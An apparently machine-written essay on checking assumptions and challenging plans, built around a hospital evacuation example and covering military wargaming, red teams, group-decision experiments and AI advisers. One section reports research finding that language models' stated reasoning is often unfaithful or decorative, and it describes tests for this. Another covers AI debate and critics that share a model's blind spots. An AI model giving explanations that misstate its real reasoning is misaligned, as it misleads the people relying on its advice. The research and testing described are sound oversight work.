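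Real checks are imperfect. Suppose the engineer is right 90% of the time, whether or not the generators are going to flood. If the director follows his advice, she evacuates 26% of the time, and 2% of the time she stays and the generators flood. Her expected cost is 3.9 plus 2, or 5.9, so even this imperfect check is worth about 9.

The value of a check also depends on how uncertain she was beforehand. A perfect check is worth most, 12.75, when the chance of a flood is at the 15% tipping point. It is worth only 1.7 at 2% and 1.5 at 90%, because the answer would rarely change what she does. If she has several assumptions to check and one engineer, she should send him first to the one where the answer is most likely to change a costly decision, which may not be the most uncertain one.

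Words for probability are not always precise enough to act on. On ODNI's scale, "very unlikely" covers probabilities from 5% to 20%. An analyst could correctly use it for a 6% chance of a flood, when the director should stay, and for a 19% chance, when she should evacuate. The director needs the number, or at least to know whether it is above or below the 15% tipping point.

An engineer can't check the figures of 100 and 15, because they are judgments about harm that the director has to make. If she scored a flood at 60, the tipping point would rise to 25%, and staying would be the better choice at a 20% risk, with an expected harm of 12 against 15 for leaving. The calculation also leaves out her attitude to risk. She might refuse to accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe even though staying does less harm on average.

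An adviser that gives only a recommendation and a rationale might instead say, "Stay. The journey would be dangerous for frail patients, ambulances are scarce along the coast, and the building came through the last two hurricanes undamaged." Those reasons may all be true, but she could spend the evening confirming them and still know nothing about the generators, which the decision depends on.

A list of reasons for a plan can be accurate and persuasive but omit the thing that would make the plan fail. Such an omission is harder to miss if the adviser also has to state what must be true for the plan to work, and at what point the recommendation would change. The advice might then read: "Evacuate, unless the chance of the generators flooding is below 15%. We put it at 20%. Maintenance can find out more by hour 18."

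### Does an AI adviser's advice depend on the assumptions it lists?

A language model can easily write that last paragraph of advice, but it may list the generators because such lists usually mention them, while its recommendation depends on something else. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Much of the research on faithfulness concerns the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

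Reading the explanation carefully is not enough to judge this, because an unfaithful one can be perfectly plausible. The usual approach is to change something and see whether the answer changes. *LIFT* (2025) replaces one step of the written reasoning with a false statement and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls:

faithfulness of a step = log *p*(answer with the original step) − log *p*(answer with the altered step)

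If the probability drops from 90% to 30%, the score is about 1.1 (using natural logarithms). The score is 0 if the step does not change the probability.

A cruder test, which needs no access to probabilities, is to delete one sentence of reasoning at a time and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied this test to 16 frontier models as they judged whether a text was positive or negative and solved school maths problems. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the sentences proved necessary, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, did better. But visible reasoning does not guarantee a better score, since Grok-4 scored lower on the positive-or-negative task with its reasoning mode on than with it off.

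These figures may overstate the problem for a hospital. A model can give the same answer after a sentence is removed because another sentence makes the same point, or because the question is so easy that the model needs no reasoning. Choosing between evacuation plans is harder and involves more conflicting considerations, and newer models are now in use. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model's answer depends on every sentence of its rationale.

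*RFEval* (2026) adds the requirement that the reasoning influence the answer and agree with it. If a model reasoned that the generators would probably flood, then recommended staying without giving a reason, it would fail on consistency even if each sentence made sense on its own.

The director cannot simply look up a faithfulness score before choosing a system. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but use different methods. Google DeepMind has published separate research but does not report such tests systematically in its safety framework reports. Outsiders can do some of the missing testing, and one group has tested 18 frontier models. Earlier work concentrated on proprietary systems or a single model family, but *Lie to Me* (2026)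 tests a wide range of models whose weights anyone can download. It also cites evidence that training models for consistent reasoning can narrow the gap between what they write and how they reach their answers.

Even a published score might not apply to evacuations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that existing measures are proxies based on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. The director's staff would do better to test the system on the hospital's own decision.

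*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a simple version of the test. It changes one factor in the prompt, then checks whether the decision changed and whether the explanation mentions that factor. The test has four possible results when applied to an AI adviser's list of assumptions.

| | The advice changes | The advice stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The assumption is on the list** | The advice depends on it, as stated | The assumption is decoration |
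| **The assumption is not on the list** | The advice depends on something hidden | The system was right to leave it out |

The staff could give the system the director's costs and ask for advice with the chance of a flood at 5%, then again at 30%, changing nothing else in the request. The system should recommend staying the first time and evacuating the second. Trying 10% and 20% would show whether its advice changes near 15%. If it recommends evacuation every time, the generators are on its list but don't affect its advice. The staff could then vary details that are not on the list and should not matter, such as the order of the options or the name of the hospital.

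The staff should ask each question in a new conversation, so that the system cannot see its previous answer and stick to it. This is an advantage over testing a human officer, who would remember the previous answer. The staff should also ask each question several times, because a model's answers vary between runs and a single changed answer may be due to chance.

The changes have to be realistic. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, notes that if a diagnosis changes only after an implausible alteration to the case, the explanation may not be clinically useful. Likewise, it would not help the director to learn that the AI adviser would recommend staying if there were no hurricane. The study also distinguishes between citing facts that support the current answer and naming a realistic change that would make a different answer better. The director needs her adviser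 to do both.

Before running any tests, the staff can ask the adviser what would change its advice, then score it on how many of its answers prove correct. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), on turning models' internal states into readable text, proposes giving a description credit in proportion to the predictions it gets right about what would happen if something changed. If the adviser named five changes that would alter its advice and tests confirmed four, the staff would have some reason to trust the list and would know which item to remove.

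An adviser could pass all these tests and still be wrong. A system that reliably switched to evacuation at a 50% chance of flooding would be consistent with its stated assumption, but given the losses the director faces from each choice, its advice would be bad at every probability between 15% and 50%. She can catch that error herself because the tipping point is simple arithmetic, which she can check without knowing how the system reached it. She can also send someone to measure the generators. It is harder for her to check whether the system left something off the list, so the staff should spend most of its testing time on factors the adviser never mentioned.

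## What do red cells and red teams add, and does challenge improve plans?

People who write a plan have trouble noticing what they left out, so a headquarters gives that job to somebody else. The red cell tries to beat the plan in a wargame. The red team questions the reasoning behind the plan and may conclude that the staff has been solving the wrong problem.

At the hospital, the red cell would play everyone whose choices could disrupt an evacuation, such as the ambulance company, the drivers and the other hospitals along the coast. A red team would instead ask why nobody had counted the patients who could safely go home, or why the staff assumes the generators can't be moved.

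The Joint Chiefs of Staff added an appendix on red teams to JP 5-0 in 2017. US joint doctrine describes a red team as an independent group of trained people who explore alternatives, including from the point of view of adversaries and others. Many writers also use "red team" for the opposing side in a wargame, which confuses two different jobs.

### One turn of a wargame

Wargaming runs in short cycles of action, reaction and counteraction. NATO planners can play a course of action phase by phase, area by area, or by the conditions it has to bring about. Playing by phase matches the way people think but tends to lead to long arguments about tactics. Playing by conditions takes less time and helps planners identify decision points, though they may overlook the most dangerous thing the enemy could do.

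Suppose the director's staff plays the full evacuation. The *action* is her order at hour 20 to move all 200 patients, which would take 36 hours and finish at hour 56, four hours before the storm. In the *reaction*, the officer playing the ambulance company announces that another hospital has also decided to evacuate and will get half the vehicles from hour 30. By then about 56 patients have left. At half speed, another 83 can leave before the storm arrives, leaving 61 in the building. In the *counteraction*, the staff puts patients who can sit upright on school buses and keeps the remaining ambulances for those who can't.

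The players then stop to assess what happened. In NATO's version, specialists comment, a referee settles the outcome, and a scribe on each team revises the list of risks, decision points and questions for the commander. The scribes might also record casualties, extra forces the plan turned out to need, and branches to prepare. The hospital's scribe would write down the 61 patients, the need for buses, and a question for the ambulance company about who gets priority under its contract. The next cycle starts where this one ended, and the red cell might then play the bus drivers.

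An officer at a table said the company would split its fleet, but that doesn't show that it would. For this reason, NATO planners enter a finding in the synchronisation matrix, the timetable of who does what and when, only after they have confirmed it as a fact. The hospital can confirm this one with a telephone call.

For the same reason, NATO's 2026 doctrine cautions that wargame results "do not validate or invalidate" a course of action. Planners should treat them as data points about risks and opportunities. Each game reflects one set of player choices and referee rulings, and a different red cell might have left the ambulances alone and closed the bridge.

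More games would help, but they take time. Ideally, planners play each of their own courses of action against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy course. The hospital has three plans, so it would need six games. At three hours each, they would take 18 of the 20 hours the director has to decide.

### A red cell overruled

In July and August 2002, U.S. Joint Forces Command ran an exercise called Millennium Challenge to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for defeating an enemy quickly by using better information to choose where to strike. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the exercise involved more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations and combined live forces with computer simulation. It cost $250 million.

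The scenario was set in 2007. Blue, the American side, faced Red, a force that held the south of a country on the Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red and described what happened in a report to the Pentagon, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The report stayed classified for more than two decades. The Pentagon released part of it eleven years after a researcher requested it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024).

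Red started in a poor position because the controllers had barred it from laying mines or attacking Blue's ships as they entered the Gulf. Blue then issued a list of demands that expired on 27 July. Van Riper tried twice to open talks and failed. He decided that an attack was coming and that he had to strike first. On 26 July he rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and Blue did not react. He then attacked the fleet with ships, aircraft and missiles together.

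A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage and judged that Blue had lost major warships and four amphibious ships. He later learned that a fault in the linked simulations had stopped Blue's defences from shooting down air-launched missiles, so he recalculated without those hits, which saved one cruiser. The controllers nevertheless ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that they had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise".

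On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Real troops were about to carry out an airborne landing and needed a safe route, so the controllers told Red's air-defence units to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and hit them, and planned to turn off any that survived. They also refused Van Riper permission to use chemical weapons. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers had the Red garrisons on two of them surrender. Blue's sensors could not find the Red commander, so the controllers scripted his location each day from 5 August until his planned death on the 9th.

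The controllers had a reasonable case for putting the ships back. If most of the fleet had stayed sunk, thousands of people would have had little to do for the rest of the exercise, and units that had come to practise a landing would have missed the chance. But the command had also set out to test a concept, and no result that the controllers scripted could count as evidence for it. The experiment's plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, which did not include rejecting it. The final report described the exercise as the most extensive and realistic assessment of the command's concepts to date, which is hard to reconcile with the opponent's radars being switched on and off to suit Blue.

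Van Riper commanded the losing side in a game he thought unfair, so his account deserves some suspicion. It is more credible because he reproduced the controllers' messages, with their dates and times, and graded each fault, rating several (such as biased news coverage and the constantly changing rules for fighting at night) as having little effect. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) reached a similar verdict, reporting that teachers of wargaming use the exercise as an example of how not to run one. Anderson had served on Van Riper's side, though, so this is not an outsider's opinion.

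The red cell still found things that Blue could have used. Blue's planners expected that after they destroyed Red's communications network, Red would fall back on mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Red instead sent messages by courier and used flashing lights from the control towers to launch aircraft. In Dewar's terms, Blue's assumption that Red would turn to phones was load-bearing and highly vulnerable, and it took an opponent who chose his own tactics to expose it.

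The hospital director may need to do what the controllers did. If the first wargame ends with 61 patients stranded, she might rule that the ambulance company keeps its promise, so that the staff can rehearse the rest of the evacuation. That is sensible for a rehearsal, but she can't then tell the board that the plan survived a wargame.

### The Army's school for red teams

The U.S. Army once ran a school for this kind of criticism, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. According to Coffee or Die Magazine, the school began in 2004, after a Pentagon team found that groupthink and rigid preconceptions were slowing the American response to insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. A U.S. Army article (2014) gives the founding year as 2006. Officers spent up to 12 weeks there reading strategy and psychology and practising techniques for testing a plan.

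The school no longer exists. In October 2020 its director said that the Army would stop funding it on 1 October 2021 and spend the school's $2.5 million on other priorities. Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020) reproduces the statement. The Marine Corps had already closed its own red-team school at Quantico, Virginia.

Graduates disagree about whether the closure was a mistake. Bryce Hoffman, the school's first civilian graduate, called it unfortunate. He credited red teams with improving the decisions behind the troop "surge" in Iraq and the raid on Osama bin Laden, but he also runs a business that teaches red teaming. In *On Red Team's Closure*, the blogger logos52, another graduate, called the closure "100% justified". He argued that the tools took weeks of workshops and that leaders who used them hesitated over events nobody had foreseen. He would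 have kept about a fifth of the course.

Neither of them could point to a comparison of plans made with and without a red team. Such comparisons come from business schools and psychology departments, and mostly involve groups working on invented problems.

### What experiments on devil's advocates found

Researchers have mainly compared three ways for a group to reach a decision. In *devil's advocacy*, some members propose a plan and others attack it. In *dialectical inquiry*, the critics must also build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides then debate. In *consensus*, members discuss the problem until they agree.

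Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) ran the best-known comparison, with groups of MBA students who analysed a business case. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their group, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of the decision. This drawback of conflict matters in a hospital, where people who argue over the plan may have to load ambulances together hours later.

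In a later analysis, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) compared each group's work with the average quality of what its members had produced alone. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. This suggests that conflict helps by making group discussion add more to what members can do alone.

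These results come from managers as well as students. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-rising middle managers over a longer period. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a computerised management game. Dialectical inquiry put the simulated companies in a better long-term position than either of the other methods. Participants also liked it most, which contradicts the earlier finding on satisfaction.

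Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled the research on devil's advocacy and found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, similarly concludes from past research that both techniques beat unchallenged advice from an expert, which is close to what a director gets from an AI adviser that makes a single recommendation.

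So assigned criticism probably improves plans, at least on problems that fit into a classroom session. Evidence from working teams is less encouraging. De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that teams with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse, as did teams with more personal friction. These are correlations, and a team may be quarrelling because its work is already going badly. But they are a good reason not to assume that more argument is always better. The experiments, by contrast, limited criticism to a set stage of the procedure.

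### Sincere dissent and imagined failure

A devil's advocate does not have to believe the criticism, and listeners know that. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested whether this matters by comparing groups that included someone who sincerely held a minority view with groups that included a devil's advocate. They used three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissenters led the others to produce more original ideas than any of the three versions did. In a companion study the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of new arguments for the view they already held.

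Organisations keep appointing devil's advocates because people want the benefits of dissent "without the conflict or dislike" (Spirituality & Health, *How to Make the Best Decisions*, 2018). De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 study by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion.

The director should therefore find out who already disagrees before she appoints someone to argue against the plan. If the head of nursing thinks full evacuation would kill people, her objections are likely to make the others think harder than the same points read out by a pharmacist assigned to object. Nemeth measured ideas, though, not whether the final decisions were better. And if everyone agrees or the dissenters keep quiet, having the pharmacist read out objections is much better than having nobody object.

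The *premortem* avoids the problem of sincerity by having everyone criticize the plan at once. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it, and the Army's school taught it. The director would ask her staff to imagine that it is next week and the evacuation has been a disaster, then give each of them five minutes to write down why. Nobody has to attack a colleague's plan, because the exercise starts by assuming it has failed.

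Supporters often say the technique makes people 30% better at identifying the causes of future outcomes. The figure comes from experiments by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), which did not test whether people's explanations were correct and so do not support the claim. Participants explained past or future events, described as either certain or uncertain. They gave longer explanations, with more specific causes, when they took the outcome as certain, and it made little difference whether they imagined looking back on it.

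Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem itself. Participants read a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university and then reviewed it in different ways, such as listing its weaknesses or listing points for and against. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan the most. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad and people were too sure of it, but the study could not show whether that was the case, and Klein had invented the technique. A premortem takes five minutes, so the director may as well try it. She should judge it by whether somebody writes down a cause that she can check.

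### Language models as critics

A language model can criticize a plan within seconds, and unpopularity doesn't deter it. Logos52 argues that because models can produce dozens of criticisms in minutes, the hard part is now knowing which ones matter.

Chiang, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used a language model as devil's advocate in groups that were already getting recommendations from another AI system. The model argued against the majority's opinion in some groups and against the AI's recommendation in others. Arguing against the recommendation showed promise in helping groups follow it when it was right and not when it was wrong, generally without making the task feel like much more work. But Nemeth's results suggest that people may discount the model's objections because it was assigned to disagree. Her experiments involved only human dissenters, however.

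Another approach is to have two models argue against each other in front of a judge. Researchers usually compare this *debate* with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge must decide whether to believe it. An AI adviser that gives the director one recommendation and a rationale is a consultant in this sense.

Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues (2023) first tested the idea with people arguing. Judges answered questions about a long text that only the people arguing could read, and were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues (2024) then used language models as the debaters on the same kind of task. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

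Kenton, Siegel, Kramár and colleagues (2024) extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for an answer chosen at random, but this comparison is harsh because it made the consultant wrong half the time by design. When the models could choose which answer to defend, judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, however, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not.

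The hospital director is often in that position. She hasn't read the engineer's survey of the generators, and two models that have read it could show her which plan it supports by quoting the relevant lines in a debate. Debate would help her much less with the question of how many deaths on the road would justify moving everybody, because neither model knows anything about that question that she doesn't. Also, one of the answers in these experiments was known to be right, whereas two evacuation plans may both be wrong.

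Letting models discuss a question with no separate judge has a weaker record. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that most of the improvement credited to these discussions came from taking a majority vote at the end, which needs no discussion. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that discussion could lower accuracy, because models dropped correct answers after reading another model's faulty reasoning. If the director uses several models, she should have each one record its answer before it sees the others'.

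### When the critic shares the adviser's errors

If the adviser and its critic are the same model, they were trained in the same way on the same text, so whatever led the adviser to overlook the fuel store may lead the critic to overlook it too. An army would have the same problem with a red cell that had attended all the staff's meetings and believed everything said there.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the adviser makes a serious error in 10 plans out of 100. A critic that catches 80% of those errors leaves 2 bad plans. If the critic shares most of the adviser's blind spots and catches only 40%, it leaves 6. In both cases the director sees that the plans have passed a review, so she may trust the 6 bad plans more than if they had not been reviewed.

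Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 language models made the same errors. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-choice question would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

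Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. When they used models to grade other models' answers, the graders favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. The most capable model available may therefore be a poor critic of an adviser that is nearly as capable.

These figures come from questions with known answers, so they don't measure how often two models would overlook the same fault in an evacuation plan. The director should still use a critic from a different developer than her adviser, but she shouldn't expect too much from that alone. She could also give the critic documents the adviser never saw, such as the ambulance contract or the maintenance log.

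Her staff can measure the overlap on their own kind of problem. They could plant ten faults in a sound plan, such as a generator in the basement or the same nurse on duty in two buildings, and have the adviser and the critic review it separately. If each finds seven, the critic may have caught all three that the adviser missed, or it may have found the same seven and added nothing. In the second case, the staff would do better to ask someone like the night porter to review the plan.

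## Do people decide better from several options than from one worked-out plan?

Developing alternatives to a plan takes time that the staff could spend on making the plan work. A staff that develops three courses of action can give each one roughly a third as much effort, and soldiers have argued since at least the Second World War about whether the two extra courses are worth the time.

The best-known case for a single plan is the memorandum behind the maxim of "completed staff work", which came from the head of the U.S. Army's military police, the Provost Marshal General, and his office. In *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, Lerch (1942) told staff officers to keep studying and rewriting until they had "a single proposed action – the best one of all you have considered". They were not to consult their chief about the details along the way, and usually they would give him one document,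 ready to sign, with no comment attached. First, they should ask whether they would sign it themselves and stake their professional reputation on it.

Lerch wanted officers to consider several solutions but show the chief only one. His rule protects a busy chief from half-finished ideas, but he offered no evidence that it also improves decisions.

When time is very short, U.S. Army doctrine lets a commander direct the staff to develop a single course of action instead of several. The staff then aims for a plan that is good enough, even if a better one exists. This saves much time, but the Army intends it as an exception. Units in a hurry often leave out whole steps of the planning process, and most trainers at the Army's combat training centres think this often makes a mission go worse, according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned.

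### Experts who take the first workable idea

The psychologist Gary Klein, who invented the premortem, thinks experienced people are right to work on one plan at a time. He studied fire commanders and nurses caring for very premature babies and found that they rarely compared options. He explains this with the *recognition-primed decision* model.

*Concepts for intuitive and abbreviated planning procedures* (Bryant, 2005), a review for the Canadian military, describes three versions of the process. In the simplest, the expert recognises the situation, remembers what worked last time and does it. If the situation is unfamiliar, the expert looks for more information until it starts to make sense. If the remembered action seems doubtful, the expert imagines carrying it out, then either repairs it or drops it and thinks of another. The expert considers options one at a time and takes the first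 that is good enough.

Suppose the hospital's head of nursing has evacuated a building before. She remembers sending the patients on ventilators first, while the roads were empty. She pictures doing the same here, realises that each lift holds only one bed, and moves the start two hours earlier. She never compares her plan with staying.

There is good evidence that experts often work this way. In one study that Bryant cites, commanders of US Navy cruisers relied on recognition for 95% of their judgments about what was happening around them. But a study of what experts usually do can't show that they would do worse if they compared options. Bryant also points out that some quick decisions depend on slow work done earlier. Crews at nuclear power stations, for example, responded to simulated emergencies partly by applying procedures they had already prepared.

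The Army prepares small units in a similar way. Perez (2025), in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, describes a company commander who has three hours before moving out and spends one of them planning. One hour is enough because the company has already rehearsed a set of "plays", so when the commander names one, each platoon knows most of what it needs to know. Perez adds that leaders should plan this way only when they have to.

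Other researchers have measured how good experts' first ideas are. Klein and colleagues (1995) asked chess players to think aloud about four difficult positions, and the first moves they considered were far better than moves picked at random. Johnson and Raab (2003) showed 85 handball players video clips of attacks and asked what the player with the ball should do. Their first ideas were better on average than their later ones, and those who abandoned their first idea tended to end up with a worse one.

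These results support trusting a skilled player's first idea when there are only seconds to act, but they are weaker evidence about plans that take hours to write. It is easy to beat a random chess move, and when Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave chess players more time to think, both experts and weaker players found better moves than their first choices. However, the experiment tested longer thought, not working out several rival plans.

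### A planning method built on one option

*A Recognitional Planning Model* (Schmitt and Klein, 1999) turned the theory into a procedure for military headquarters. The commander works out the mission and a rough course of action at the same time, perhaps with a few trusted advisers. The staff then checks whether the idea is feasible and divides it into tasks. Next they wargame it, if possible against several enemy courses of action, and write the orders. If the plan fails at any stage, they go back and think of another.

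Schmitt and Klein propose nearly the reverse of Lerch's procedure. Lerch kept the chief away until the paper was finished, but Schmitt and Klein want the commander to supply the idea at the start, as the most experienced person in the headquarters. The hospital director would receive an evacuation order to sign under Lerch's rule, whereas Schmitt and Klein would have her tell her staff in the first hour that she was inclined to move everybody, and the staff would then try to make that work.

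Schmitt and Klein object to the throwaway plans that staffs add to reach the required three. They also point out that the staff keeps improving a plan chosen early, while rival plans tend to stay as they were until the comparison. A new idea can still come up later, but it has to be better than a plan that already works.

Schmitt and Klein's evidence comes mostly from watching Army, Navy and Marine Corps command posts. In one case, four officers wrote a revised order for a division in 35 minutes without considering several courses of action. That is fast, but no second group worked on the same problem by the standard method, so we don't know whether that method would have produced a better order. Schmitt and Klein also never saw a wargame lead a staff to abandon a plan. They think this is because staffs catch bad plans earlier, but the wargames may also not have tested the plans hard enough.

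An Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth tried the method for two weeks in 2003. Participants guessed that it took at least 30% less time than the standard process, but some worried that they were rushing through mission analysis to get to the plan.

### Army captains try both ways

The most useful direct test is an older study, *Early Decisions and Concurrent Option Comparison in Problem Solving Groups* (Lussier, 1992). It tested captains at an Army staff school that taught them to list several options, score them against weighted criteria and choose the best. Each group of 11 had to buy training devices with a fixed budget, place them around the country, hire people to run them and divide the training among Army units. The problem had many good answers, and Lussier could score each one objectively.

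In the first experiment, he randomly assigned 73 groups to four conditions. In one, the groups worked as they liked. In the other three, one member of each group had instructions to make the others compare options, with more help in each successive condition.

| Condition | Groups | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 19 | 345 |
| Told to compare options | 16 | 296 |
| Told to compare, with detailed advice on how | 19 | 320 |
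| Told to compare, with advice and sample options | 19 | 275 |

The differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment did not show that comparing options does harm, but it also gave no sign that comparing them helps. Scores varied so much within each condition that a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, and only about half of the instructed groups identified two or more options.

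Among those instructed groups, the ones that considered several options scored 324 on average, and the ones that didn't scored 263. This gap doesn't show that comparing options works, because the groups left alone scored 345 and only one of those 19 compared any. Lussier's explanation for the gap is that a badly organised group was likely to fail both at following its instructions and at solving the problem.

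In a second experiment, 33 groups had 90 minutes to sketch three plans and pick one. Each sketch only had to cover which device to buy, how many, and where to put them. The groups then spent two hours detailing the plan they picked and about half an hour looking for mistakes. They scored 434 on average. Every group's detailed plan delivered at least some training, whereas about 16% of the groups in the first experiment produced one that delivered none.

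That is a large improvement, but Lussier compared these groups with the ones from the first experiment instead of randomly assigning groups to the two methods. The new groups also had a fixed timetable, a presentation to prepare halfway through and time set aside for finding errors. Any of these might have helped, so the early choice may not explain all of the improvement.

Lussier called the method *Early Decision*. It is a compromise, because groups using it considered three options but spent most of their time on one. In the first experiment, the groups that compared options took just over four hours on average to choose, in an exercise that lasted about five, which left them little time to develop the one they chose.

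If the hospital director divided her 20 hours in the same proportions, she would see three rough plans by hour 6 and choose one provisionally. Her staff would have 14 hours left to find drivers, time the lifts and look for mistakes. She would have to keep the ambulances reserved even if she chose to stay, because the report on the generators is not due until hour 18.

### Faster planning in Sweden and Canada

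Peter Thunholm, a Swedish Army officer, became interested in research because the planning methods he had learned were so hard to use in practice, according to the Swedish Defence University's *He wants to contribute to improving the work of the Armed Forces* (2021). The Swedish Army's method at the time had 21 steps. Thunholm (2000) explains in *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* (in Swedish) that training concentrated on working out at least two enemy courses of action and three of one's own, in some detail, through to the end of the battle. He objected that no such script can capture how each side responds to the other, and that officers spent too little time understanding the situation.

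His alternative, Planning Under Time-pressure, draws partly on Schmitt and Klein's model. Planners work out what they have to achieve, sketch some rough ideas, develop one into a full plan and wargame it before the commander decides. This is close to Lussier's Early Decision. A quicker version skips the rough ideas.

*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) summarises two experiments comparing that model with the older method. Officers decided significantly faster with the new model. Their plans were about as good in the first experiment and better in the second. In one comparison, groups planning for a division worked about 20% faster, and their plans were somewhat bolder and fitted the situation better.

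About 90% of participants committed to a course of action before they were supposed to choose one. If officers have privately made up their minds by then, any comparison they write afterward may only justify that choice.

The experiments were controlled, so they are better evidence than observations of exercises, but Thunholm was testing his own method and his summary gives no sample sizes. He had also acknowledged in 2000 that experts don't agree on what makes a tactical decision good. Participants were more confident in decisions they made with the new method, which is welcome only if the decisions are also better, and they were no better in the first experiment.

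A Canadian test had similar results, except on trust. *Development and Evaluation of an Intuitive Operations Planning Process* (Bruyn Martin, Bandali and colleagues, 2006) compared the Canadian forces' standard process with one in which staffs develop a single course of action at a time. The newer process was more efficient, produced better planning documents and gave participants less work. But they trusted it less and expected it to lead to more errors, and more serious ones. Some were reluctant to commit to a single plan.

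Only a few teams took part, they had little experience of the new process, and the two scenarios were similar enough that they could learn from the first and do better on the second. The Canadian results are therefore a reason to try the method, but too weak to show that it is better. The participants' worry about committing to a bad plan too soon also matters, because a short exercise might not reveal how much harm such a mistake would do.

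### What alternatives do for judgment

The best-known evidence for considering several options comes from business. The management researcher Paul Nutt, who spent years interviewing people about their organisations' decisions, found in a 1993 study of 168 decisions that only 29% had involved more than one alternative. Chip and Dan Heath report in *Decisive* (2013) that, in Nutt's research, decisions about whether to do a single thing failed 52% of the time in the long run, compared with 32% for decisions with two or more alternatives.

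Nutt studied decisions with real consequences, unlike those in classroom exercises, but he could not randomly assign managers to consider either one or three sites for a new factory. Managers who look at three may have more time, a better staff or a less domineering boss, any of which could also improve their decisions. Lussier's first experiment has the same problem. The difference of 20 percentage points may therefore overstate how much a second option would help a manager who has only one.

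Psychologists have better evidence that thinking about alternatives makes people less overconfident. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. Those who wrote down a reason their answer might be wrong then gave confidence ratings closer to how often they were right. Writing down reasons in favour made no such difference. Hirt and Markman (1995) found that any plausible alternative helped, even if it was not the opposite of what people expected.

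Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to think of ways a past event could have turned out differently. People who had to list ten found it hard and became more convinced that the actual outcome was inevitable. If the hospital's staff had to invent ten evacuation plans, they might take their difficulty as a sign that the first was the only sensible one.

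These experiments tested confidence, mostly with simple questions, so they do not show that people who consider alternatives make better plans. Confidence still matters, because the director may not reserve any ambulances if she is too sure that the generators will stay dry.

Intelligence agencies have tried to make weighing alternatives routine. Richards Heuer developed a method at the CIA called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which an analyst lists several explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Analysts using this method on the tanker trucks in Iraq would have had to list ordinary supply work as well as chemical weapons, and they might then have noticed that the pictures fitted both.

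Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those trained in it did not follow all its steps. The evidence on whether it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes, was mixed, and the method may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. An earlier, smaller study by Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that the method reduced this bias only in people with no experience of intelligence work.

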